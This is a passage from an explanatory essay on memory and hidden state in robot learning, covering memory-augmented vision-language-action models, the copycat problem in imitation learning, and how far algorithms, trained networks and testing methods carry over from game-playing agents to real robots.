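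Cherepanov and colleagues first trained agents that received the full state, including the facts that the robot would normally have to remember, and these agents solved the tasks. Agents that had only camera images and joint readings did much worse when there were more colours to choose from, even with an LSTM. The difference can't all come from memory, because the full state also spares the agent from interpreting images. But both groups used the same arm and movements, so physical difficulty can't explain why the second group failed.

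Researchers are also adding memory to *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Many of these models use only the current image. That works for picking up a visible cup, but not for pressing three buttons in order if pressing a button doesn't change how it looks.

*MemoryVLA* (2025) describes a model that stores visual details and abstract summaries of what it has seen, retrieves the relevant ones at each step, and merges similar entries to save space. On real robots, it beat a strong model without such a memory by 9 percentage points on ordinary tasks and by 26 on long tasks that depended on earlier events. We would expect this pattern if the memory helped by recovering hidden state, but the smaller gain on ordinary tasks suggests that much of what robots are currently tested on requires little memory.

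In *MemER* (2025), one model picks only a few images to keep from the robot's recent experience and gives written instructions to a second model that controls the arm. This allowed a robot to use information from minutes earlier, such as which objects it had seen in which containers, without processing every image again. RMBench and Robocasa-Mem extended this kind of testing in 2026.

More history doesn't always help, though, because a policy trained by imitation may learn the wrong thing from it. Suppose recordings of a human driver contain ten readings a second, and the driver switches between the brake and the accelerator once every ten seconds on average. A policy that repeats the driver's last action will be right 99% of the time. If a policy sees a few past images, it can infer the last action from the car's motion and score very well in training while ignoring the traffic lights.

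On the road, this policy stops at a red light and stays there when the light turns green, because its recent observations show it standing still. Researchers call this the *copycat problem*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a policy that can see the brake light on the dashboard learns to brake whenever that light is on, although the light only comes on as a result of braking. The policy drives better when the dashboard is hidden, even though it then has less information.

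The problem varies with the type of model. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025), Torne and colleagues studied *diffusion policies*, which produce a movement by gradually refining random numbers. They confirmed that performance often drops as the history gets longer, but found that these policies tended to make too little use of the connection between past and future actions, rather than too much. Training the policies to predict their past actions as well as their future ones roughly tripled the success of those with long histories across four real and six simulated tasks.

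In these cases, the robot has the history it needs but fails because it learned to use that history badly. Game-playing agents have this problem less often because they can learn from the consequences of their own actions. An agent that keeps copying its last move will lose, and over millions of practice games it will learn not to. Many robots learn instead from a limited number of human demonstrations, because practice on the machine is slow and risky. The difficulty of collecting data therefore makes hidden state harder to overcome, and treating the two as separate obstacles understates their combined effect.

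### What carries over from games

The fourth premise is ambiguous because three things could carry over from games to machines: the algorithms that train an agent, the trained networks, and the methods for testing them.

Game-playing algorithms have transferred well to real-world control. OpenAI trained its robot hand with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and training code as OpenAI Five. Konvoy's investor newsletter, *Q2 2025 Gaming Industry Report Released*, presents this reuse as a contribution from gaming to robotics. Loon's balloon controller used a descendant of DQN, the algorithm that played Atari games.

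These examples are weaker evidence about hidden state than they may seem. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five and the hand, is a general method that researchers had already tried on simulated robots and Atari games. DQN's descendants came from games that show nearly everything. The parts that dealt with hidden state on the real machines were often specific to them, such as the balloon's statistical model of the wind. Learning to track hidden poker cards does not teach a team how to estimate the wind. Tao and colleagues observe that different forms of partial observability pose different challenges, and that system designers often try to get around it with inputs designed by hand for each environment.

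The evidence that trained networks transfer is weaker. *D2E* (2025), one of the more direct attempts, trained a model on more than 1,000 hours of recordings of people playing computer games, then trained it further on robot tasks. The model succeeded in 96.6% of trials on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. This suggests that watching games can teach a network something useful about how actions change what it sees. But most LIBERO tasks keep the relevant objects in view, so the result is weak evidence that skill at handling hidden state carried over.

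Physical Atari reports that a policy gets worse when it moves between two robots of the same design, playing the same game, so a policy trained in StarCraft can't be expected to work on a robot without a lot of further training. It is more realistic to hope that a network trained on games will need less practice on the robot than an untrained one. To test whether hidden state in the games matters, researchers could train one network on games that hide their state and another on versions of the same games that show it, then compare how quickly each learns a robot task that requires memory. POPGym Arcade already has such pairs of games.

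Testing methods carry over most easily from games to real control, since they don't depend on a particular body or set of rules. Ellis and colleagues exposed the weakness of the original StarCraft benchmark by training agents that could hardly see the battle. The same test would show whether a robot that appears to search for a cup is following a fixed routine. Cherepanov and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without the full state essentially applies the memory-improvability test to a robot arm. Engineers can run a version of it on a real robot by tracking every object with extra cameras around the room, then switching those cameras off and measuring how much worse the robot does.
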